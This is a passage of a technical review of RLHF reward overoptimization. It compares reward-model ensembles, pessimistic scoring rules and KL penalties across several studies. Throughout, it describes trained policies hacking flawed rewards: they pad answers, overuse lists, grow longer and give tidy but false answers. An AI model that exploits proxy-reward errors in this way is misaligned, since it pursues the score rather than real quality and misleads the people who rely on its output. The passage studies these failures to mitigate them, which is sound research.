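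When α is very large, the penalty for changing the weights keeps the adversary from moving them, and the formula becomes the mean rule. When α is close to zero, the penalty almost disappears, so the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score and the formula becomes the worst-case rule. Moving all the weight to one of K models incurs a penalty of α · log K, so the effective reward exceeds the lowest score by at most that amount. With five models and α = 0.1, the difference is at most 0.16 points.

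For larger α, the formula can be written as a series that begins

m − v/(2α) + κ₃/(6α²) − …,

where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative if the outliers are mostly low. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero, and m − v/(2α) is exact. This is the variance-penalty rule with λ = 1/(2α).

Hahami and colleagues bring the policy's KL penalty into the formula by setting α equal to the penalty's coefficient, β. The effective reward becomes −β · log E[exp(−r/β)], and its approximation becomes m − v/(2β). They set the two coefficients equal for simplicity, but write that they "need not coincide" and allow α to be any multiple of β.

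Setting α = β produces a simple policy, which is one argument for it. With only reward model i, the best policy would multiply each response's reference probability by exp(rᵢ/β) and then rescale. With several models, the mean rule multiplies it by the geometric mean of these factors, and the formula with α = β multiplies it by their harmonic mean, which gives small values more influence. A second argument supports making α any fixed multiple of β, not α = β in particular. Both are measured in reward points, so with α tied to β in this way, doubling every score and β leaves the policy unchanged.

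The derivation also assumes pessimism without proving it right. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian approach, which averages over the uncertain reward instead of assuming an adversary, leads to β · log E[exp(r/β)], where uncertainty raises the effective reward. The case for lowering it therefore depends on the concern that training will push the policy toward responses the reward models score too highly.

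### The example at different values of β

The table below applies the formula with α = β to responses A and B, next to the variance approximation.

| β | A, exact | B, exact | A, approximation | B, approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.78 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.42 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | −1.84 | 0.98 | −18.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | −1.98 | 0.80 | −198.00 |

At β = 10, the adversary raises the weight of the model that scores B low from 20% to only 29%, and B still ranks above A. At β = 1, that model gets 97% of the weight and B drops below A. The ranking flips at a β of about 2.6.

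This means the KL penalty can affect the direction in which the policy moves as well as the distance. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often. With the mean rule, the best policy gives B 52% of the time at β = 10, 73% at β = 1 and almost always at β = 0.1. With the formula, the shares are 52%, 20% and almost zero. Reducing β first moves the policy slightly toward B and then strongly toward A, which could not happen with a fixed reward. If α stays constant while β changes, the scores stay constant too, so the KL penalty sets only the distance and pessimism sets the direction. If an experiment changes α and β together, we cannot attribute its result to either one.

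The approximation works at β = 10 but fails badly for B at β = 0.1, where it gives −18, far below the lowest score from any of the five models, −2. The exact formula never goes below the lowest score. The approximation can because it assumes a normal distribution, which has no lowest value, so a nearly unconstrained adversary can push the reward down without limit.

Hahami and colleagues show the same failure with ten models, eight of which like a response while two do not. They still recommend the approximation as the default for small ensembles, because the later terms in the series are hard to estimate from a few models. Even the variance is uncertain. For normally distributed scores, its relative error is √(2/(K − 1)), or about 71% with five models, and reducing that to 10% would take 201 models. This is a good reason not to trust estimates of the later terms, but the exact formula uses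 the scores directly and doesn't require those estimates. Hahami and colleagues also divide by K − 1 when estimating the variance, whereas Coste and colleagues divide by K. For B this gives a variance of 5 instead of 4, so the same λ produces a 25% larger penalty.

### Why the formula gives 50 and experiments use 0.5

With α = β, the variance penalty should have weight λ = 1/(2β), which is 50 at β = 0.01. Coste and colleagues used weights of 0.1 and 0.5 in PPO experiments with that β, and found that most reasonable weights worked well. The formula's weight is therefore 100 to 500 times as large as the ones that worked.

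Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may compensate for poor calibration, where the ensemble's variance does not match the real uncertainty about the reward. Poor calibration would explain the whole gap only if the variance were 100 to 500 times too large, making the standard deviation 10 to 22 times too large. Offsets between the models could inflate the variance. But the more familiar problem is that the members are too similar, which makes the variance too small and would require a λ above 50.

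The available calibration tests cannot settle this. *RewardUQ* found that several kinds of ensemble gave bounds on preference probabilities with average errors below 0.01. But its measure counts an error only when the true frequency falls outside the bounds, so bounds that are much too wide get a perfect score. The result therefore does not rule out an inflated variance. The tests also used existing preference data rather than responses from a policy trained against the ensemble, where calibration could be worse.

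The approximation explains part of the gap. With five models and λ = 50, the penalized score always falls below the lowest individual score if that score is more than 0.08 points below the mean. Most of the serious disagreements are larger than this. At β = 0.01, the exact formula gives −1.98 for B. A variance penalty would need a λ of about 1 to match the formula for B and about 21 for A, so no single λ works for both responses. Where the models disagree strongly, though, the λ that the formula implies is much closer to 0.5 than to 50. At such a small β, the formula is within 0.02 points of the worst-case rule, so a developer who accepts α = β could use the lowest score instead.

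The remaining explanation is that α and β should have different values. Under λ = 1/(2α), the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 correspond to α values of 1 and 5, far above the policy's β of 0.01. There is no obvious reason for them to match, because the right α depends on how wrong the reward models might be about a response, while the right β also depends on how long training runs and how stable it is. Coste and colleagues also used a variance penalty of 0.5 for best-of-n, which has no β. Hahami and colleagues trained no policies, so they have no evidence that equal coefficients work better than separately tuned ones.

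Other methods weight the uncertainty penalty and the KL penalty separately. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), which learns a distribution of rewards instead of training an ensemble, subtracts a separately weighted uncertainty estimate from the reward. Zhai and colleagues use one coefficient for the KL penalty and another for the standard deviation. They argue that the KL penalty can be weak for the responses that need it, because when the policy gives a bad response less often than the reference policy does, the log-ratio for that sample is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. The uncertainty penalty can still lower the reward for such a response if the models disagree about it. To prevent the two penalties from interfering, they train the policy with PPO on the uncertainty-penalized reward alone and apply the KL penalty as a separate loss based on the squared log-ratio,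 which cannot be negative.

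## Experiments that combine ensembles with a KL penalty

Experiments support using a reward-model ensemble together with a KL penalty, but the size of the benefit depends on how well the penalty is tuned. In a synthetic test, a pessimistically scored ensemble with a weak penalty beat a single reward model with its best penalty. On human preference data, ensembles with members from different pretraining runs also beat single models, although plain averaging did about as well as pessimism. With the smallest reward models, tuning the penalty weight β separately for each method removed most of the ensemble's advantage.

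### Pessimistic scoring with a weak penalty

Coste and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy on 10,000 example answers before any reinforcement learning. The policy then generated two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled the better one. In the noisy version, they flipped a quarter of these labels.

They trained five reward models of each size on the full set of labels. The main runs used models with 44 million parameters, about 1/160 the size of the gold model, and other runs used 7 million or 1.3 billion. The reward models predicted held-out labels correctly 60–75% of the time. They then ran PPO for 3,000 steps against either a single reward model or the whole ensemble, with several values of β. They also ran PPO for 6,000 steps against the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, because the policy changed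 more slowly with them.

With no KL penalty, the worst-case and variance-penalty rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of β = 0.01 stopped the late decline in gold reward, with no visible loss of final quality. Training with a single reward model required β = 0.2 to avoid the decline, and the policy ended with a much lower gold reward. At every β in the noisy-label sweep, the pessimistic rules matched or beat the average single model, and their advantage was largest when the penalty was weak.

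The ensemble's practical advantage is smaller than the 20-fold difference in β suggests. A developer who wants the best final policy would train against a single reward model with β = 0.01 rather than 0.2, because 0.01 gave the highest final gold reward, even though gold reward had peaked before training ended. The fair comparison is therefore between a single model and an ensemble that both use β = 0.01. In that comparison, the gold model scored the variance-penalty policy's answer above the single-model policy's answer 63.0% of the time with noisy labels and 60.2% with clean labels. These figures varied by about 3 percentage points depending on which of the five single models was used.

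The scale of the scores affects how strongly a given β acts, but differences in scale explain little of the 20-fold gap. If five models gave independent, normally distributed scores with equal spread, averaging them would shrink the spread by a factor of 2.2, and taking the lowest would shrink it by a factor of 1.5. Real ensemble members partly agree, so the true factors are smaller.

The pessimistic rules also did better than averaging in this experiment. With the 7-million-parameter reward models, the mean rule beat single models 50.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the worst-case rule and 59.0% for the variance penalty. With the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the mean rule reached 56.2% and the variance penalty 63.1%. Coste and colleagues describe choosing β separately for each method only in the 44-million-parameter runs, where the mean rule needed β = 0.1 with noisy labels. At the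 other sizes, the mean rule may therefore have done worse partly because its KL penalty was too weak.

### How far to trust the synthetic result

Most of the PPO figures, including the sweep over β, use one random seed for policy training. Coste and colleagues justify this by the low variation they saw between seeds. They ran the main comparison with three seeds, but all three used the same five reward models, so the experiment does not show how much the result would change with a different set of five.

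That variation could matter, because individual reward models behaved quite differently. In one set of best-of-n runs, the model with the worst loss on held-out comparisons did not overoptimize, while others with better losses did. A developer therefore could not have used validation loss to identify the model that was safe to optimize against. This favors using an ensemble, which removes the need to choose one model, but it also means that an ensemble can more easily outperform the average single model than one that happens not to overoptimize.

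The main comparison also uses, for each method, the β that produced its highest final gold reward. This is fairer than using one β for every method, but a developer cannot see the gold reward and would have to tune β with human judgements or another substitute. Choosing the best of several noisy results makes every method look somewhat better than it is.

The advantage also remained when the group flipped 35% of the labels, reduced the amount of training data, or used larger reward models. Ensembles of four and five performed similarly, and both did noticeably better than ensembles of three.

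Sample answers suggest that a policy can earn a higher gold reward by repeating itself less, even when its answer is false. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that Seattle–Tacoma was a major hub. Pessimism removed this repetition, which the gold model penalizes, but the variance-penalty policy's tidier answer placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is just to the south.

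### The same test on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human comparisons instead of labels from a larger model. They used a 770-million-parameter T5 model as the policy for summarizing Reddit posts, and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 for continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant. For each task, they again compared ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run with ensembles whose members came from five different runs.

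They trained a separate policy at each β, from 0.01 to 0.5 for summaries and up to 0.3 for the assistant. Every run lasted 20,000 steps, which they describe as roughly enough to converge, although the runs with the smallest β may not have converged. They evaluated the final version of each policy.

Their main evaluator was a T5-XXL reward model, larger than any model in the ensembles. On summary pairs, it predicted held-out human preferences with 79.5% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for the largest reward models under test. On the assistant task, it was only slightly more accurate than those models, at 71.5% compared with 69.2%. It was also trained on the same preference data, so it could share their errors.

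At the same KL divergence from the reference policy, policies optimized against ensembles with different pretraining seeds earned higher rewards from this judge than those optimized against single models or ensembles that shared a pretraining run. Since the policies had moved equally far, this is direct evidence that a better score changes the direction in which the policy moves.

To show how the penalty and the ensemble interact, the table gives the judge's average reward for summaries at each β. The reward models had 220 million parameters, the smallest size. Higher rewards are better, and zero has no special meaning.

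| β | Single model | Mean, shared pretraining | Mean, different pretraining | Mean minus standard deviation, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 | −0.33 |
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.79 | −0.78 | −0.77 |
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

At β = 0.01, averaging five models from different pretraining runs raises the reward by 0.97 over a single model, but this β is a poor choice for every method in the table. When each method uses its best β, the averaged ensemble leads the single model by only 0.05, and the pessimistic rule leads it by 0.15. A single model with a well-chosen penalty therefore achieves nearly all of the gain that the ensemble appeared to add.

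Here too, the KL penalty is still necessary with an ensemble. Reducing β from 0.03 to 0.01 lowers the averaged ensemble's score by 0.47 points and the pessimistic ensemble's by 0.71. Both still overoptimize at β = 0.01, which was enough to prevent overoptimization in Coste and colleagues' experiment, so that value is not a safe default for ensembles in general.

With a strong penalty, all the methods give almost the same result. For a large β, the best policy's average gold reward is approximately

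average under the reference policy + Cov(gold, proxy) / β,

where Cov is the covariance between the two rewards over the reference policy's own responses. A scoring rule can affect the result only through this covariance, and dividing by a large β makes any difference between rules small. The reward models also tend to agree on these responses, so the covariances are similar to begin with.

Hahami and colleagues also conclude that averaging is enough when β is large, but only because their formula weakens pessimism as β grows. Eisenstein and colleagues kept their scoring rules fixed, and the results still converged because the policies stayed close to the reference.

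### The lead after tuning the penalty

For larger reward models, the ensemble keeps its advantage when β is tuned for each method. The next table shows the highest reward that Eisenstein and colleagues report for each method across all values of β, with the β that produced it in brackets. The members of each ensemble come from different pretraining runs. An asterisk marks the lowest β reported for that task and size.

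| Task and reward-model size | Single model | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | −0.40 (0.1) | −0.34 (0.03) | −0.25 (0.03) |
| Summaries, 770 million | 1.51 (0.03) | 2.04 (0.01*) | 2.02 (0.01*) |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 1.73 (0.01*) | 2.37 (0.01*) | 2.40 (0.01*) |
| Assistant, 220 million | 1.43 (0.1) | 1.75 (0.05) | 1.70 (0.05) |
| Assistant, 770 million | 1.83 (0.05) | 2.29 (0.025*) | 2.29 (0.025*) |
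| Assistant, 3 billion | 2.32 (0.025) | 2.65 (0.01*) | 2.69 (0.01*) |

Except with the smallest summary models, averaging improves on a single model at its best β by 0.32 to 0.64 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size in the judge's scores corresponds to a predicted 58% to 65% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. The ensemble's best β is also lower than the single model's in five of the six rows. A more reliable score lets the policy move further before the errors outweigh the gains.

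These results show that an ensemble with a penalty usually beats a single model with the best penalty. This settles only half of the question about complements, because the sweep omits β = 0 and so does not test whether the combination also beats an ensemble without a penalty. For the 220-million-parameter models, the penalty fairly clearly helps, since both ensembles got worse as β approached its lowest value. For the larger models, the ensembles did best at the lowest β reported, so a weaker penalty, or none, might have done better still.

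The table also compares pessimism with plain averaging, and pessimism adds very little. Subtracting the standard deviation changes the best reward by between −0.05 and +0.09 compared with the plain mean. The results don't include a measure of variation between repeated runs, so differences this small could easily be noise. In ensembles with a shared pretraining run, the pessimistic rule did worse than the mean in four of the six cases, by up to 0.19 points. The group also tried the worst-case rule and found it generally inferior to the others.

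This conflicts with Coste and colleagues' finding that the pessimistic rules were clearly better than the mean. Label noise may be part of the reason. In their best-of-n experiments, the mean rule overoptimized only when they had flipped a quarter of the labels. Human labelers often make the same kinds of mistakes, but random flips push separately trained models toward different errors, which a pessimistic rule can detect more easily.

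### A second judge and a more cautious verdict

The T5-XXL judge could share the reward models' errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used the language model PaLM 2 Large, which had not seen the reward data, to choose between each policy's responses and the starting model's. They presented each pair in both orders, sampled eight answers per order and took the majority vote. Because of the cost, they ran this check only for the 3-billion-parameter reward models.

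Policies trained with ensembles also did better than those trained with single reward models on both tasks when PaLM 2 judged them. With different-pretraining ensembles, policies had equal or higher win rates at a lower KL divergence, and the advantage was particularly clear on the assistant task. But PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization than T5-XXL's scores did, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from the reference. For the same large reward models, the ensembles' T5-XXL scores were highest at the weakest penalty. Given the PaLM 2 results, those scores are weak evidence that developers could reduce the penalty further.

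Ensembles helped less on a third task, where the reward measured whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. The improvements were small whichever way the group formed the ensembles. The group suspects that all the reward models gave high scores to the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries, so their scores differed too little for an ensemble to help much.

Eisenstein and colleagues call the KL penalty and better reward models complementary because the penalty does not correct the reward model's errors. It also restrains the policy when all the evidence favours a response that the reference policy rarely gives. And staying close to the reference policy does not guarantee staying close to the reward model's training data. In the assistant task, people compared responses written by a different language model, with 52 billion parameters, so the reward models could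 be unreliable even for answers typical of the reference policy.

They are nevertheless more negative about ensembles than Coste and colleagues. At weak penalties, the judge's reward fell for single models, for many ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run, and for ensembles of the smallest size whose members came from different pretraining runs. Their title describes ensembles as mitigating reward hacking without eliminating it. They also examined specific flaws that every member of an ensemble rewarded.

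They attribute the difference partly to their use of human preference data and partly to method. Coste and colleagues plotted each policy's rewards and KL divergence during a single run, where a policy may not yet have reached the highest reward available at that divergence. Training each policy close to convergence gives it more opportunity to exploit the reward model. The longer runs probably also made the test harder, since 20,000 steps is almost seven times 3,000, although a step is not the same amount of optimization in both experiments.

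### Later studies test parts of the combination

Several later papers include both an ensemble and a KL penalty, but they do not vary the two together. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) wanted to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. They put three output layers, or heads, on one shared model instead of training three complete reward models, and used the lowest of the three scores. The policy and the reward models each had 1.3 billion parameters, the gold model had 6.7 billion, and the training labels included 25% noise.

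In results averaged over three seeds, PPO on a single reward model showed the usual rise and fall in gold reward. The three-headed model prevented most of the fall and performed about as well as three separate models. The separate models needed at least three passes through the training data to prevent overoptimization, while the three-headed model needed one.

We can learn little about the KL penalty from this experiment. Ahmed and colleagues include one in their objective but don't give a value for β, and it is unclear from their formula whether the penalty measures distance from the original policy or from the policy before the latest update. They also didn't train a policy on the average of the three heads, so the gain could come from averaging rather than pessimism. They chose three members because they read earlier work as showing no benefit from a fourth or fifth, although Coste and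 colleagues had reported a noticeable improvement from three to four.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* compares a KL penalty with ensembles of four reward models that use either the worst-case or the variance-penalty rule. It also tests a new method, which assigns a low value to any token that rarely or never occurs in similar contexts in the reward model's training data. The policy had 7 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had 774 million to 2.7 billion, and the gold reward model had 8 billion. The new method reached the highest gold reward at all three proxy sizes, while most alternatives overoptimized.

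Response lengths suggest that the methods restrained the policy in different ways. Under plain PPO and the variance-penalty rule, responses grew almost to the maximum length the experiment allowed. They stayed shorter under the worst-case rule and the KL penalty. The paper treats the KL penalty and the ensembles as separate baselines and reports no run with both, so it is unclear whether adding a KL penalty to the variance-penalty rule would have stopped the growth. The pseudocode for the paper's own method keeps a KL term, so the method's success does not show that the penalty is unnecessary.

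A smaller test in the same paper used GPT-4o instead of the gold model as the judge and trained policies against a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows how often each policy beat the starting model.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, single reward model | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Worst-case rule | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| The paper's own method | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The worst-case rule kept the policy from becoming worse than the starting model, but the policy improved little. This test did not include a run with a KL penalty as the main defence, so it cannot show whether a tuned penalty would have done the same with less computation.

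In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) took β = 0.01 from Coste and colleagues' experiments and used it for every method. They trained several expert networks together, merged them into one reward model, and compared it with ensembles of four 1.1-billion-parameter models that used the mean, worst-case or variance-penalty rule. GPT-4.1 nano judged the final policies' answers.

They don't compare the ensembles directly, but they compare each one with the same merged models. Their strongest merged model beat the mean ensemble by 4.4 percentage points (wins minus losses), the variance-penalty ensemble by 10.2 and the worst-case ensemble by 16.8. A weaker version lost to the mean ensemble by 5.3 points but beat the variance-penalty and worst-case ensembles by 6.9 and 17.4. The mean rule did better than the pessimistic rules in both comparisons, even though the shared β should, if anything, have favoured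 the pessimistic rules. In the experiment it came from, β = 0.01 was the best value for the pessimistic rules with noisy labels, while the mean needed 0.1.

This indirect comparison is only suggestive, because a policy can do well against one opponent and badly against another. It is also limited because Fu and Xue copied β from another study and tested no other values, and the best β for these reward models could have been different for each rule. Still, the result agrees with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that most of an ensemble's benefit comes from averaging.

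In their timings, scoring a batch took 1.54 seconds with four reward models and 0.38 seconds with one, and training the four took about four hours instead of one. A KL penalty requires the reference policy's probabilities but no additional reward models, so an ensemble has to improve on a well-tuned penalty by enough to justify the extra computation. Lambert notes that many other forms of regularization appear in one line of research and disappear from the next generation of models, while the KL penalty remains.

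In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue that a reward model trained to be pessimistic makes the KL penalty unnecessary. They trained a policy on such a reward using PPO with no penalty. On Reddit summaries, the policy moved far from the training data and generally did as well as or better than policies from existing methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which has a KL penalty built into its objective. But that comparison changes the training algorithm as well as the reward, so it does not isolate the penalty's effect.

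Xu and colleagues, however, made their reward pessimistic by fine-tuning a single reward model, not by using an ensemble. They trained it to lower the scores of responses that best-of-n selects while still fitting the human comparisons. This can lower a response's score even when several independently trained models would all overrate it. An ensemble provides no basis for lowering such a score, so their success without a KL penalty might not extend to ensembles.

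The table below sets out what each study varied and what its results imply for using both methods.

| Study | Factors varied | Best setting | Verdict on using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Single model and three ensemble rules, each at several β; reward-model size and label noise | Worst-case rule or variance penalty with β = 0.01 | Complements in a synthetic test with one set of reward models |
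| Eisenstein and colleagues | Single model and two kinds of ensemble with several rules, at five to seven β for most sizes | Different pretraining runs, with β from 0.01 to 0.05 depending on size and task | Complements for small reward models; unclear for large ones because β = 0 is missing; averaging gives most of the gain |
| Ahmed and colleagues | One model, three heads or three models, with the worst-case rule | Three heads, which match three models at lower cost | No verdict, because β does not vary |
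| *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* | KL penalty and two ensemble rules, tested separately | The paper's own method | No verdict, because no run combines an ensemble with a penalty |
| Fu and Xue | Three ensemble rules at β = 0.01 | Their merged model; among the ensembles, probably the mean | No verdict on the penalty; no sign that pessimism improves on averaging |
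| Xu and colleagues | Pessimistic reward without a penalty, against existing methods | Pessimistic reward without a penalty | Suggests that pessimism can replace the penalty, but with a single fine-tuned reward model instead of an ensemble |

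## Which reward errors each method catches and misses

A pessimistic ensemble can lower the score of an overrated response only if its reward models give that response different scores. A KL penalty can hold back a response only if the reference policy rarely produces it, because making a common response more likely adds few nats of KL divergence. Early stopping has roughly the same limit. Reward errors therefore fall into four cases, depending on whether the reward models' scores differ and whether the response is common under the reference policy.

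| | The reference policy often gives the response | The reference policy hardly ever gives it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward models disagree | Pessimism lowers the score; a KL penalty and early stopping do little | Pessimism lowers the score; a KL penalty and early stopping also hold the response back |
| The reward models make the same mistake | No defence works well | A KL penalty and early stopping hold the response back; pessimism does nothing |

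The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty implies that the rarer a response is under the reference policy, the larger the reward error needed to make it common. Suppose the reward overrates one kind of response by e points and otherwise scores all responses equally. If the reference policy produces that kind with probability q, it makes up more than half of the best policy's responses once e exceeds β · ln((1 − q)/q), where β is the KL coefficient. The table gives this threshold in reward points.

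| Share under the reference policy | β = 0.05 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.69 | 6.9 |

Under the KL penalty, a rarer response needs a larger reward error to dominate the policy's output, but the required error grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. A 1-in-1,000,000 response needs an error only twice as large as a 1-in-1,000 response does.

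### Errors that the reward models disagree about

If the reference policy already gives an overrated response half the time, a policy that gives it every time has a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats from the reference. A KL penalty weak enough to allow useful learning will do little to prevent this shift. A pessimistic ensemble can prevent it if at least one reward model does not overrate the response.

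Zhai and colleagues point out that the KL penalty can even raise the reward for a bad answer if the policy gives it less often than the reference policy does. Suppose the reference policy gives such an answer once in 1,000 tries and the trained policy gives it once in 2,000. If training samples that answer, the log-ratio is −0.69, so at β = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.07 points to the answer's reward. If the reward model also overrates the answer by 3 points, both terms push its probability up. Once the trained policy gives the answer 1% of the time, the penalty subtracts only 0.23 points.

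The KL penalty still measures distance correctly here, since giving the answer more often brings the policy closer to the reference. But the reference policy itself tends to give some bad responses. Zhai and colleagues' squared log-ratio removes the bonus, but minimizing it still raises the probability of any response that the policy gives less often than the reference does. Their uncertainty penalty does not have this effect.

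The test of the uncertainty penalty used Reddit summaries, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, an ensemble of five adapters on a small reward model, and a 6-billion-parameter gold model that relabelled the preference data. Over four seeds, policies trained on the ensemble's mean reward overoptimized significantly. Adding the penalty eliminated the decline in gold reward, although the proxy reward ended lower. Averaging cannot explain the gain, because the baseline also used the mean of the same kind of ensemble.

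Zhai and colleagues' ablation removed only the uncertainty penalty. They report no run that keeps this penalty and drops the KL term, so the experiment shows that pessimism can help when added to a KL penalty, but not that it can replace one. The ablation also doesn't vary β, and a stronger KL penalty might have prevented some of the same decline. Zhai and colleagues warn that the uncertainty penalty may be too large for good answers close to the reference policy, where disagreement between reward models can be harmless.

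When the reference policy rarely gives the overrated response, a developer can use either a strong KL penalty or a pessimistic ensemble to guard against the error. Suppose one of five reward models overrates a one-in-a-million response by 10 points and the others score it correctly. The mean rule overrates it by 2 points, which is enough for the response to dominate the policy's output at β = 0.05 but not at β = 0.5. The worst-case rule removes the error at either value. Pessimism can therefore replace a strong penalty here, which leaves the policy freer to move toward better responses. Errors of this kind plausibly explain why Coste and colleagues' pessimistic ensembles needed a much weaker penalty than single models did.

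### Errors that every reward model makes

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the difference between shared and individual errors mathematically. In their simplest model, each reward model's error on a response is s + uᵢ, where s is the same for all K models and the uᵢ are independent of s and of each other. Then

variance of the mean score's error = Var(s) + Var(u)/K

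expected variance across the models = Var(u) · (K − 1)/K.

Adding models shrinks only the individual part of the error. The disagreement doesn't depend on s at all.

They also proved that a shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone. Suppose five reward models all rate a bulleted answer 2 points above the same answer in prose. The bullets might make the answer 2 points better, or they might add nothing and all five models might be wrong. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as new human judgements or an exact check of the answer.

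Afrin and Shihab audited four real reward models and found that the average of their scores was only about as reliable as the average of 1.5 models with independent errors. This implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors. At that correlation, averaging any number of models would be less reliable than averaging 1.8 independent ones. The estimated correlation could be too high or too low because the errors were measured against another learned model. Mistakes that only that model makes look like errors shared by all four, which raises the estimate, while mistakes it shares with them go undetected, which lowers it.

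A second test compared the scoring rules. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five reward models together picked one. The 32 solutions included a correct one for about 37% of the problems. The mean rule picked a correct solution for 10.0% of the 120 problems, and the worst-case rule and an uncertainty penalty each did so for 10.8%. That difference is well within the noise. The reward models evidently missed many correct solutions in ways that pessimism could not fix, though this was a single task with a very weak solver.

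Eisenstein and colleagues documented how shared errors affect trained policies. They looked for features of the responses that had changed dramatically during training, then tracked five of them in policies trained with a KL penalty. The rewards came from mean-rule ensembles of 770-million-parameter reward models from different pretraining runs.

| Task | β | Change during training | Preference data |
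|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.05 | Lists appear in roughly 50% of answers | Lists in about 8% of preferred and of rejected answers |
| Reddit summaries | 0.01 | Length doubles | Preferred summaries slightly longer |
| Reddit summaries | 0.01 | Longest passage in common with the post doubles | Slight preference for copying |
| Factual summaries | 0.03 | Summaries get much shorter | None used |
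| Factual summaries | 0.03 | Numbers become rarer | None used |

Eisenstein and colleagues picked these features by hand because they had changed so much, so the table shows that shared hacks exist but not how common they are. Only three of the five policies trained on individual members came to write lists in roughly half of their responses, so the members may not have rewarded lists equally. The paper plots only the ensemble that averages the members' scores. A pessimistic ensemble that used the lowest score might have reduced the number of lists somewhat.

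They attribute the failure to how ensembles estimate uncertainty. The estimates are good near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but too low far from that data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way. In an invented example, five reward models learn from summaries of 20 to 40 words, in which longer ones really are better. For each additional 10 words, the models add 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 points. They therefore score a padded 120-word summary 7.2 to 8.8 points above a 40-word one. The worst-case rule still favors the padded summary by 7.2 points, and subtracting the standard deviation favors it by 7.5. A variance penalty eventually reverses the preference, because the variance grows with the square of the added length while the mean grows linearly. With λ = 0.5, however, the combined score keeps rising until the summary is about 2,500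 words too long.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines preference models that favour long answers, lists and unnecessary jargon. Such preferences can come from the training data, which different random seeds do not change. If jargon happens to be more common in the preferred answers, every model trained on those comparisons can learn to treat it as a sign of quality.

Using models from different families doesn't guarantee protection against reward errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports training on the average judgement of four language models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy on school mathematics improved at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The Qwen evaluator was also the model being trained, and an average can rise because one member's scores become much too high. The result is therefore strong evidence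 against relying on averaging, but weaker evidence that all four models shared the same flaw.

### Whether a KL penalty would stop a change of style

The KL penalties in Eisenstein and colleagues' runs did not prevent the five hacks. A rough calculation for the list habit shows why. If the reference policy uses lists as often as the preference data do, raising their share from 8% to 50% adds at least 0.61 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.05, this lowers the average reward by 0.03 points. By the threshold given earlier, the ensemble needs to overrate lists by only 0.12 points for the best policy to use them half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response with a 0.12-point advantage wins only 53% of comparisons.

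To keep lists at 10% of answers despite the same advantage, β would have to be about 0.5. At 0.3, the largest value Eisenstein and colleagues tried on this task, the larger judge's reward was already down to 0.64, compared with 2.29 at the best β. That judge may also give lists higher scores, so some of the difference could come from the hack. Still, a penalty strong enough to block a style change that adds little KL divergence also blocks much of what the policy should learn.

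*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested a stronger KL penalty against another stylistic habit, answers growing longer during RLHF. The team trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies on three datasets, with a single reward model for each, and tripled β from 0.04 to 0.12. The last column of the table shows the share of the proxy-reward gain lost at the higher β.

| Dataset | Tokens before RLHF | Tokens, β = 0.04 | Tokens, β = 0.12 | Reward gain lost |
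|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (questions) | 100 | 230 | 120 | 44% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 | 257 | 250 | 64% |
| RLCD (conversation) | 59 | 94 | 97 | 27% |

The stronger penalty removed most of the extra length on WebGPT but hardly any on Stack, and on RLCD it made the answers slightly longer. On all three, simulated annotators preferred the answers from the weaker penalty. Raising β further kept the policy from converging.

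Singhal and colleagues also compared answers of similar length to estimate how much of the reward gain came from something other than length. Tripling β changed that share from 2% to 15% on WebGPT, from 53% to 57% on Stack, and from 27% to 19% on RLCD. The larger KL penalty reduced the total gain on all three datasets but didn't consistently increase the share unrelated to length, as one would expect if the penalty mainly controls how far the policy moves.

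A KL penalty is more useful against shared errors on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. In another experiment, the group replaced the reward model with a reward only for approaching a target length. On the conversation data, policies trained with the usual penalty gave answers that averaged 98 tokens and beat the starting model's 64% of the time, about as often as policies trained on the learned reward. Without a penalty, the answers averaged 163 tokens and won only 51% of the time.

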